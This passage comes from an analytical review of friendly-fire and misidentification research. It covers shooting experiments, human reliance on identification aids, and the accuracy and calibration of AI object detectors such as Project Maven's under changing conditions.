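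Changing the actual share of enemies has had clearer effects. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), Kyle Wilson, William Helton and colleagues had small groups of volunteers use infrared guns against research assistants who played friends and foes. The volunteers fired faster and shot more friends when most of the people they met were foes. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the opposite error, missed targets, when targets are rare. Observers looking for tools among cluttered objects missed about 7% of them when half the images contained one, but about 30% when one image in a hundred did.

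A measured false-alarm rate depends partly on the setting. Soldiers who have just fought their way down a street may shoot too readily at the next person they see, while a guard who has watched harmless people for months may miss an attacker.

### Failing to hold fire

Shooters may sometimes fire at the wrong person even when they can see clearly who it is. Wilson, Helton and colleagues compared their shooting exercise with a standard laboratory test, the sustained attention to response task. Digits appear on a screen about once a second, and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. According to *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, 89% of the digits usually call for a press. People wrongly press for 30–50% of the 3s, but fail to press for only 5–10% of the other digits. People who press faster also make more wrong presses.

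Researchers disagree about the cause of these errors. One explanation is that the mind wanders in a dull task and the participant never takes in the digit, and the other is that people adopt a fast, lenient strategy because pressing is nearly always right. Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*, argue for the lenient strategy. They showed each stimulus just long enough for people to recognise it and then masked it, which left no time for an inattentive participant to catch up. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a soldier whose attention has drifted needs rest or an alert, while one who has slipped into a rhythm of firing needs to slow down and may gain little from a clearer image.

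A study of soldiers gives some support for a link between attention and shooting accuracy. In *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) tested 356 US Army soldiers at two bases. Using a realistic rifle in a simulator, each soldier saw life-size pictures of 25 people pointing a weapon and five unarmed people, each for one second. At both bases, soldiers who were more accurate on an attention test also did better on the shooting drill. However, because the drill included only five unarmed people, a single wrong shot lowers a soldier's accuracy on unarmed people by 20 percentage points.

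The correlation also does not show that both tasks depend on attention, because people who are willing to slow down do better on both. For this reason, Seli, Jonker and colleagues (2013) proposed adjusting attention test scores for speed in *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs*. Researchers still use unadjusted errors as a substitute for shooting decisions. *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation*, a 2026 study of sleep deprivation during a military exercise, analysed wrong presses because they resemble wrong shots, but left out failures to press. Without both, it is hard to tell whether tired people see less well or have changed their threshold for pressing.

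### Can training reduce wrong shots?

The best-known positive result comes from Biggs, Cain and Mitroff's *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, 88 people played a Nintendo Wii game in which they cleared rooms of armed men without hitting civilians. Those who were worse at stopping an action they had begun hit more civilians. The researchers then randomly assigned 57 of the players to three one-hour sessions of practice in either withholding responses or searching for objects. Those who practiced withholding responses tended to hit fewer civilians afterwards, while those who practiced searching did not improve. Duke Today (2015) reported that the researchers did not yet know which part of the training had worked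 or how long the benefit would last.

Harris and colleagues ran a stricter test, publishing their analysis plan in advance. They enrolled 73 students to practise finding an armed person among five pictures, in six half-hour sessions at home. One group also had to ignore a conspicuous coloured distractor that sometimes appeared. Among the 49 students who completed enough of the training, that group did no better than the rest on a shoot/don't-shoot test, either straight afterwards or a month later.

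The result from Harris and colleagues is weaker evidence against Biggs and colleagues than it first appears. Ignoring a distractor during a search is a different skill from stopping a response, and searching was the control condition in the earlier experiment. Harris and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect a large effect. On wrong shots, their data were about equally likely whether or not the training worked (a Bayes factor of 1.04). They note that Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, found benefits in live-fire exercises, but that the field is small and the published studies may be mainly the successful ones.

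Both groups of students made fewer wrong shots when they repeated the test, so improvement in a study without a control group may come from repetition alone. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, seven of 24 people fired on an unarmed person before training against live opponents with non-lethal ammunition, and none did afterwards. Seven changes in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 64, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. The participants' judgement may have improved, or they may have learned what sort of trick to expect from the scenarios.

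It is easier to show that training makes people shoot faster than that it improves their restraint. In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024) randomly assigned 52 police cadets to either training in where to look and what to attend to or traditional marksmanship training. The first group became quicker to respond and to hit the target. The researchers could not report any results on wrongful shots, the error that matters most to a bystander.

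### From the laboratory to the field

Most of these tasks contain far more people to shoot than a street does.

| Study or task | Participants | Share who should be shot, or signals that call for a response |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Smith | 30 staff, students and others | 50% |
| Harris and colleagues | 49 students | 42% |
| Zanesco and colleagues | 356 soldiers | 83% |
| Standard attention test | Varies | 89% |

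At Bryant and Smith's approximate error rates, 81% of the figures a player shot at would be enemies if half of all the figures were enemies. If only one figure in 20 were an enemy and the error rates stayed the same, the share would drop to 18%. The rates would probably change, since people shoot less readily when enemies are rare, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

Fear is harder to reproduce. Greitzer and Andrews doubt that simulations can replicate battlefield conditions well enough to produce the biases they describe, and note the ethical problems of trying. Participants who feel no fear are not necessarily more careful, because nobody dies when they fire wrongly. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, an earlier police study, cadets with live ammunition behaved more cautiously than they usually did with non-lethal equipment. Laboratory experiments may therefore understate errors caused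 by fear and overstate errors caused by treating the task as a game.

Bryant's project abandoned its plan to test its findings in the field. Organisers of military exercises did not want to change their training to suit an experiment. At one promising exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who direct aircraft onto targets and whose decisions were among the most important, were staff running the event, so they produced no data.

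## Experiments on people using an automatic identification aid

A soldier using an automatic identification aid can rely on it when it is wrong, which researchers call misuse, or ignore it when it is right, which they call disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) measured both in one experiment, reported in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*. Ninety-one college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and judged whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. Some worked alone, and the others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

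Students who had the aid gave the wrong answer 27% of the time when it was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The aid did not cause all of the errors students made when it was wrong, because students working alone would also have got some of those slides wrong. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability.

These rates are per opportunity, and a good aid gives few opportunities for misuse because it is rarely wrong. The table applies the two average rates to all 226 slides.

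| Aid is right | Errors made when the aid was wrong | Errors made when the aid was right | Student's error rate | Aid's own error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 6 | 26 | 14% | 10% |
| 75% of the time | 15 | 22 | 17% | 25% |
| 60% of the time | 24 | 18 | 19% | 40% |

With the best aid, about four in five of the student's errors come from overruling it, and the student would make fewer errors by accepting every answer. With the worst aid, most errors come from accepting its answers, but the student is still far more accurate than the aid. The three groups probably differed from the average, so the table is only a rough guide. It still shows how the same behaviour can support warnings about both over-reliance and under-reliance.

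### Why "unknown" does not mean "enemy"

Bryant describes a version of IFF for individual soldiers. Like IFF for aircraft, it can confirm only friends. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The aid shows "friend" if it receives a reply and "unknown" if it doesn't.

If everyone present is either a friend or an enemy, then

P(enemy, given "unknown") = e / (e + f(1 − e))

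where e is the share of enemies and f is the share of friends whose transponders fail. The next table works this out for a place where half the people are enemies. It also shows what an ideal shooter would do, meaning one who thinks both kinds of mistake equally bad, knows the failure rate, and has a d′ of 1.9 by eye, about the same as the players in the Canadian computer game.

| Friends' transponders that fail | Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy | Enemies shot | Friends shot, among those whose transponders fail | Friends shot, among all friends |
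|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 83% | – | 17% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 28% | 14% |
| 25% | 80% | 95% | 41% | 10% |
| 10% | 91% | 98% | 60% | 6% |

As the aid improves, friends as a group become safer, but a friend whose transponder fails is in more danger, because the shooter has better reason to take the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was probably in this position. The ideal shooter still looks at the target before firing. A shooter who treats "unknown" as "enemy" will shoot every friend whose transponder fails. If a quarter of transponders fail, this rule is worse than having no aid.

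The chances in the table also fall quickly when enemies are rarer. If a quarter of transponders fail and one person in 20 is an enemy, an "unknown" has a 17% chance of being an enemy, compared with 80% in the table. Civilians weaken the evidence further because they never carry transponders. Suppose a village holds 10 enemies, 30 friends and 60 civilians, and a tenth of the friends' transponders fail. The aid will show "unknown" for 73 people, of whom 10 are enemies, so an "unknown" raises the chance that a person is an enemy from 10% to 14%.

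Several things probably lead people to read "unknown" as "enemy" anyway. The shooter has two choices and the aid has two answers, so it is natural to match them up. The display can encourage this. In a later Canadian experiment, the aid was a blue light on the rifle, and the researchers described the unlit state as meaning "not-a-friend". Most of these experiments also contain no civilians and as many enemies as friends, so an "unknown" is an enemy more often than it would be on patrol.

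Because the best response to "unknown" varies, counting how often people agree with the aid does not show whether they rely on it too much. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) solved this by comparing each player's decision threshold with the best one for the conditions. If p is the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy and both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

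where c is the distance from the midpoint between the two bell curves, in standard deviations, and a negative value means being readier to shoot. For p = 0.8 and d′ = 1.9, c is −0.73. Someone whose threshold is lower than that relies too much on "unknown", and someone whose threshold is higher relies on it too little. The method works in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the value of each mistake. A frightened soldier may have a low threshold because he values his own life more than the formula assumes, and his shots alone would not distinguish that from misplaced faith in the aid.

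In the Toronto experiment, players struggled to estimate how reliable the aid was. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were only weakly related. Bryant takes these results as a sign that trust links belief to reliance, and that players' trust was poorly matched to the aid's accuracy. The players' poor estimates support the second conclusion, but it does not follow from the correlations.

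### Broken aids and late information

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech thesis, describes an experiment in which twelve US military police soldiers fired live ammunition from M16 rifles at friendly and threat targets. The rifles carried an identification aid that was 100% or 60% reliable, and the soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid's reliability and the goggles both affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot. Neither significantly affected how many threats they missed, and using the aid did not noticeably slow them down.

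Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, works out from the published statistics to about 78% for the aid's reliability and 43% for the goggles. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only twelve people. The statistics also imply a third condition besides 100% and 60% reliability, presumably shooting without the aid, so the 78% probably includes the benefit of having an aid at all. The effect of the aid also depended on how well the soldiers could see, probably because people who see poorly rely on it more.

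Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested the rifle light and a hand-held tracker, which displays the positions of friendly soldiers, though these can be out of date. Twenty-four people played the game with the light, with the tracker and with neither. With either device, they shot a larger share of the enemies and a smaller share of the friends than with no device. Neither device was better than the other.

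In a second experiment, another 24 people used the tracker, which sometimes showed positions ten seconds late. The players shot about as many enemies as before but significantly more friends, whether or not the researchers had told them about the delay. A friend walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 metres in ten seconds, so the tracker shows no one where he now stands, which gives the player a reason to shoot him. A player who knows about the delay still can't tell from the tracker where the friend has gone. Players could have ignored the tracker and relied on their eyes, but apparently few did.

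### Trust and actual use

Armies often ask operators whether they trust an aid, hoping to predict whether they will use it properly. Trust is a poor predictor unless it changes with the aid's accuracy and operators act on it.

Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested the first condition with 22 US Army drone operators. In an hour-long simulated mission, each operator searched a crowded civilian area for a wanted person while an experimental aid reported armoured personnel carriers. The operator had to check and then confirm or reject each alert. The aid was 90% accurate with 10% false positives for half the operators, and 70% accurate with 30% false positives for the other half.

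Scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ between the groups. The researchers had expected a difference of about one standard deviation and found less than 0.2. Operators with the better aid scored 1.36 points higher on a single question about whether they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain. The gap between the groups was also largest among the most tired operators, so Wilson and colleagues suggested that tired people are more sensitive to an aid's accuracy. The evidence for this is weak because dividing 22 people by accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves three or four in each group. Operators also rated their fatigue after the mission, so a bad aid may have added to it.

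The lack of a difference on the questionnaires is weak evidence too, because a comparison of 11 people with 11 others would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five. The researchers recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions, but their results cover only what the operators said about the aid.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured how much 17 army aviators used automation. The aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, handled four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing resources. They could give any task to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Aviators who were generally inclined to trust technology reported more trust in this automation, but neither their general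 trust nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it.

The task and the workload were better predictors of whether aviators used the automation. They chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25. When a message on the screen suggested using the automation, they were more likely to accept if they were busy. Using it improved their scores but didn't make the work feel easier, perhaps because they still had to watch it. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no detectable difference to their use of it.

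These tasks are not combat identification, and the study was small. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Its result still agrees with another Toronto experiment, in which changing how the rifle aid was activated and how it displayed its answer altered players' trust but generally not their reliance.

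### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice.

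In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. The AI was right in about half of these rounds, so the rates when its advice was wrong are roughly double. Kahn and colleagues estimate those rates at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes. This is the clearest evidence so far that a military group is less prone than the public to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it oneself.

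The reason for the gap is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain it, but within their data, people's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answers. But practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice either, and the surveys took place three years apart and in different countries, so the study cannot isolate the cause.

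The comparison of under-reliance is less useful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but they seem to count people who were right from the start and then received correct advice as having rejected it. They count people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant. For the public, 702 people had five easier rounds each, and 45% of those rounds included AI advice. That gives about 1,580 rounds, close to the study's count of 1,592. Since about half the advice was correct, 45% of all rounds with advice is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice, which is far too many to be real rejections.

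The data on the public come from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024) on 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those with the most background. The result for this last group may not apply to experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

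### Why the results conflict

The experiments probably disagree partly because people saw the machine's answer at different points. The cadets and the public gave their own answer first, as did the doctors in Campagner and colleagues' studies, and may have stuck to it. A rifle light affects the shooter while he is still deciding, so over-reliance should be more common with it. None of these experiments tested this explanation by changing the order while keeping the task the same.

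The studies also use "expert" in different senses. Someone skilled at telling aircraft apart has independent evidence against a wrong answer from the aid. Knowing about AI gives only a general idea of how it fails. Experience with a particular system helps if the user has seen it make mistakes, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had trained on theirs and learned to trust it. In the aviators' study, flight hours did not predict task scores, which is unsurprising because flying does not teach people when the study's automation will fail.

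The range of accuracy tested also matters. The live-fire experiment compared a perfect aid with one that was 60% reliable and found a large effect. The two army studies that compared 70% with 90% found little or none. People may notice when an aid is often wrong but treat any accuracy above some level as good enough. When targets are rare, the difference they overlook can be large. If one person in 100 is a fighter and an aid makes both kinds of error equally often, 8% of its "fighter" answers are right when it is 90% accurate, and 2% when it is 70% accurate.

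### Remedies

Researchers have most often tried telling people how reliable the aid is. In the Toronto experiment, players who knew the true reliability trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately than those who had to work it out. Knocton, in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, found something similar in a search for underwater mines. Designers usually set such systems to a low threshold so that they miss few mines, but the many false alarms discourage users. When participants didn't know the false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms affected how readily they reported a mine. Participants who knew the rate trusted the system more and kept a more consistent threshold for reporting.

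How the aid shows its reliability also matters. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared displays that combined the aid's answer with its reliability and displays that showed the two separately. Players relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were combined, and they were better at telling friend from foe when the symbol dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. Bryant reports the direction of both results but not their size, so it is unclear how many wrong shots the better display would prevent.

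Descriptions of an aid can also mislead its users. In the aircraft experiment, half the advisers were described as extensively tested and trained, and half as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds after advice with the stronger description and in 4.6% after advice with the weaker one. Members of the public did so in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-judged trust, and it would be sensible to prefer a tested system outside the experiment. But the advice in the experiment was right half the time under either description, so the cadets could not judge its accuracy from the description. They would probably also follow a poor system if its supplier described it as thoroughly tested.

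| Remedy | Tested on | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| A more reliable aid | 12 military police | Large: reliability explained about 78% of the remaining variation in friendly targets shot |
| A more accurate aid, 90% instead of 70% | 22 drone operators | Under 0.2 standard deviations on trust scales |
| Telling users that positions were ten seconds old | 24 game players | No detectable benefit |
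| Saying that the adviser was well tested | 236 cadets | 3.9 percentage points more changes of answer, with no gain in the accuracy of the advice |

A single reliability figure has a further weakness when the aid can only confirm friends, because the figure depends on the setting as well as the aid. "Unknown" means an enemy 80% of the time where half the people are enemies and a quarter of friends' transponders fail, but far less often on a street where one person in 20 is an enemy. The transponders' failure rate is more stable, but soldiers would have to combine it with their own estimate of how many enemies and civilians are around. The Toronto players had trouble estimating reliability even in a game with fixed rules. An aid that showed the chance that an "unknown" is an enemy in the current setting would spare soldiers that calculation, but someone would have to give it an up-to-date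 estimate of who was there.

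## Tests of AI that detects people and vehicles in images

The aids in those experiments could recognise only people who carried a transponder or a tracker. An object detector works from the image alone, so it can label anyone in view, including civilians.

### How a detector learns and how testers score it

Developers start with images in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labelled it with a class, such as "person" or "truck". During training, the model predicts boxes and classes for these images, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the human labels. One model may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI project. Good labels are hard to get. Manson told The Wire China that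 Maven first relied on military volunteers, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images.

For a new image, the trained model produces boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator sees only the boxes that score above a threshold.

Testers run the model on labelled images that they kept out of training. They usually count a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with a human-drawn box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Recall, or hit rate, is the share of the people in the images that the detector found. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. For example, if the test images contain five people and the detector draws six boxes, four of which correctly mark different people, recall is 80% and precision is about 67%.

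| Score of box | Correct? | Precision if the threshold is set here | Recall if the threshold is set here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 20% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 0.80 | No | 67% | 40% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 75% | 60% |
| 0.50 | No | 60% | 60% |
| 0.40 | Yes | 67% | 80% |

Average precision summarises the whole table. Testers take the precision at the point where the detector found each person, count zero for anyone it never found, and average over all the people, which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) / 5 = 0.68. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision for each class. If the same detector scored 0.90 on trucks, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.79, and that figure alone would not show how much worse it is at finding people.

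An operator has to choose one threshold. Developers often choose the one with the highest F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the example, that threshold is 0.40, at which a third of the boxes are wrong. F1 doesn't account for how serious each mistake is, so a threshold that suits a search for lost hikers may be far too low for choosing targets.

Testers report a detector's false alarms per image or per square kilometre, because nobody can count the places where it rightly drew no box. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested YOLO11n, a small, widely used detector, on 2,898 thermal images from drones. It found 54.5% of the people, with 0.14 false alarms per image. The images held about four people each, so around 94% of its boxes were right. At the same rates, a search of 1,000 images containing ten people in total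 would find five or six of them and produce 140 false alarms, so only about 4% of the boxes would be right.

### What "correct" meant in Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. That December, its team used a detector on live video from small ScanEagle drones to find "people, cars, types of building". UAS Vision, reprinting a Defense One report, gives the detector's accuracy as about 60% after a few days and about 80% after just over a week, during which the team updated the software six times.

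The report does not define "correct", which could mean precision or recall. In the six-box example, a single detector has 67% precision and 80% recall at the same threshold. The rise to 80% also shows how well the team adapted the software to one place, but not how well it would work in the next. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the area had more scrub, fewer buildings and some animals that had not appeared in the training video.

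Early reports were enthusiastic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described "strong praise" from the military intelligence staff who used Maven. But according to Manson's later account, as summarised in Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Both accounts could be accurate if the 80% was recall, or covered only objects that the software had already found. *Point, click, destroy* adds that early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, trees as people.

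According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified "objects" correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives the 60% as the rate for identifying a tank in good weather, and 30% as the rate in snow. A rate for tanks is weak evidence of how well the software detects people.

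The comparison also lacks false-alarm rates, so we cannot tell whether the analysts were better at recognising objects or just readier to report them. If Maven had wrongly flagged 1% of other objects and the analysts 10%, Maven's sensitivity (d′) would be 2.6 and the analysts' 2.3, making Maven better at distinguishing objects despite its lower score. The true rates may have been quite different. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test accuracy partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

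*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven went into use in Ukraine, it was still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Over 100 square kilometres, that is 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 real targets and Maven found 60% of them, about 3% of its detections would be correct, and analysts would have to reject the rest.

### Where detectors and people differ

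A detector's main advantage is the amount of imagery it can search. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, reports that an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, a thousand analysts would need a month. If the 2024 figures measure recall, a detector that finds 60% of the objects in all the images finds more objects than analysts who find 84% but can review less than 71% of the images.

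A detector also does not tire, whereas people labelling images do. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* notes that the work is tedious and that fatigue causes errors. People also become less watchful when targets are rare, but a detector with a fixed threshold misses the same share of targets however rare they are, provided that the images are otherwise alike.

Detection software can also be faster than a human analyst. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who spotted a shepherd walking into view just as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the Maven team later ran the same video through its software, the software detected him in under a second. The story shows how a detector can help protect a bystander, but it is a single case, remembered because it went well, and the account does not include how many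 other boxes the software drew.

Two analysts may disagree about a shadow, but ten drones running the same model will give the same answer to the same image, so their agreement adds no evidence. A different model may make the same mistakes. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors with very different designs, and all three failed completely in the same darkened images. One of the designs was also trained three times from different random starting points, and all three versions failed on those images.

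### When conditions change

Maven's accuracy dropped sharply when users moved the software to new places. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, Manson told The Wire China, detection scores initially fell to 10–30%. The models struggled with snow and could not tell a working tank from one whose turret had blown off. Developers had to collect new images and retrain the models, which raised the scores but took time. Soldiers sometimes caught the problem themselves. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how members of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it. They were able to do this because they had another way to judge what was on the ground.

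Armed forces seldom publish test data, so the most detailed public evidence comes from other uses. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) found that most aerial datasets devoted only to people were made for search and rescue. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used two of these. HERIDAL contains high-altitude photographs of wilderness, and SARD contains lower-altitude drone video of actors playing lost or injured people. They trained three detectors on the original clear images and set each one's threshold on similar images. They then altered the test images to simulate disasters but kept the thresholds fixed, just as a drone crew would have to use a threshold chosen before the flight. The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors at the most severe of three levels of alteration.

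| Condition | HERIDAL (337 people) | SARD (1,097 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The darkest images had about 4.5% of the original light, which corresponds to dim dusk rather than night. With a third of the original light, one detector found nobody in the HERIDAL images, while another found 45% of the people. Lowering the threshold would not have helped the first detector, because its mAP, which covers all thresholds, fell from 0.835 to 0.001.

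The difference for rain probably arose because the researchers scaled the length of the simulated streaks to the size of the image. HERIDAL's images are much larger but its people are not, so each streak covered more of a person. Simulated darkness may also differ from real darkness, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran one detector on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or night. It found 2 of the 759 people in them. Those photographs showed city streets instead of open country, which may account for some of the failure. Retraining on moderately darkened images raised recall in the darkest simulated images from zero to between 6% and 19%, but the retrained detector still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real photographs.

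Most of the simulated conditions mainly caused misses, but glare also caused false alarms. On SARD, one detector's false alarms rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 97% to 51%. An operator would notice hundreds of boxes on empty water. A failure in the dark is much harder to notice, because a screen without boxes looks the same whether the hillside is empty or the detector has stopped working. Gettysburg's crew faced a similar problem when missing IFF replies made friendly jets look like unknown aircraft. A drone can measure the ambient light, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest it could warn the operator when the detector won't work in the current conditions.

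Moving to a new location can also increase false alarms, even without bad weather. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold at one mountain location to produce a chosen number of false alarms per image. At new locations it produced 1.7 times as many in one run and up to 3.4 times as many in another. Published scores can hide this problem if the test images are too similar to the training images. In one public version of HERIDAL, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. With the thermal images, a simpler detector found 32.7% of people on the published training and test split, but only 12.3% when the researchers kept each recording entirely in one set. They call that comparison exploratory because they had chosen some settings using images that later appeared in the test. The gap is still large enough to give buyers reason to ask where the test images came from.

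### Small, still and hidden people

A person may look very small from the air. In the test images of people at sea for *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026), half of the 835 human figures cover an area smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

Movement and clothing affect detection, as does size. Venkat and Anjali flew a drone over a trail that none of their models had trained on. At 117 metres, YOLO11n's 16 highest-scoring detections included a walking person in up to 92% of frames. The detectors' top 16 included a motionless person in earth-coloured clothing in 0 to 7.5% of frames. The footage shows very few people at a single site, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

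This matters in war because fighters have more reason than civilians to wear camouflage and keep still. Suppose an area holds 90 civilians walking about and 10 fighters lying hidden. A detector with the better of the two rates for each group would find about 83 of the civilians and fewer than one of the fighters. Fighters would make up 10% of the people present but only about 1% of the people detected, so an army that took the detections as a fair sample would greatly underestimate the share of fighters.

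A detector that does well on a benchmark can fail in a real search. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier study by Manzini and Murphy of a detector that had 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on the HERIDAL benchmark. Manzini and Murphy ran it on 18,759 video frames from the search for a missing hiker, and it produced no useful lead. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

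Better sensing can help more than a better model. A team led by Schedl and Bimber combined thermal images taken along a drone's path to blur out the leaves in front of people. They found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, with one false alarm. But the drone flew about 35 metres up at one metre a second, and covered only about six hectares in eight flights. The method also needed people to keep still and be warmer than their surroundings.

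Venkat and Anjali had a larger model on the ground check the drone's 16 best detections in each image. Recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. False alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per image, but that drop could be chance, since they fell at only 6 of the 15 locations. The ground model examined crops from the same photographs, so it could not detect anything those photographs did not show.

### What a confidence score is worth

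A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detector performance under new conditions, notes that detectors often become miscalibrated when the images change. They may then give high scores to wrong boxes or low scores to correct ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that neural networks, which these detectors use, are often overconfident. In experiments on image classifiers, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) found much larger calibration errors on data from a new source than on data like the training set.

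Raw scores are also not comparable between models. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used the same rule to choose the best threshold for each of three detectors on HERIDAL and got 0.99, 0.65 and 0.45. At those thresholds, a box scoring 0.7 would count as a detection for the second and third models but not the first.

Developers can recalibrate a detector's confidence scores by comparing them with results on labelled images, but this doesn't help it find more objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a study of street scenes by Kuzucu and colleagues in which recalibration improved the scores in fog, though the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. It also cites work by Oksuz and colleagues in which most of a detector's errors on a new set of driving images were missed objects. Because a missed object gets no box and therefore no score, even perfect calibration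 can't reveal it.

Calibration also depends on how common real targets are. If they become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, boxes that used to be right 80% of the time will be right about 29% of the time, because the odds fall from 4:1 to 0.4:1. A display that combines a detector's answer with its reliability, like the one that helped the Toronto players, would therefore work only if someone kept checking the reliability figure against recent results from the same place.

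### A person is not yet a fighter

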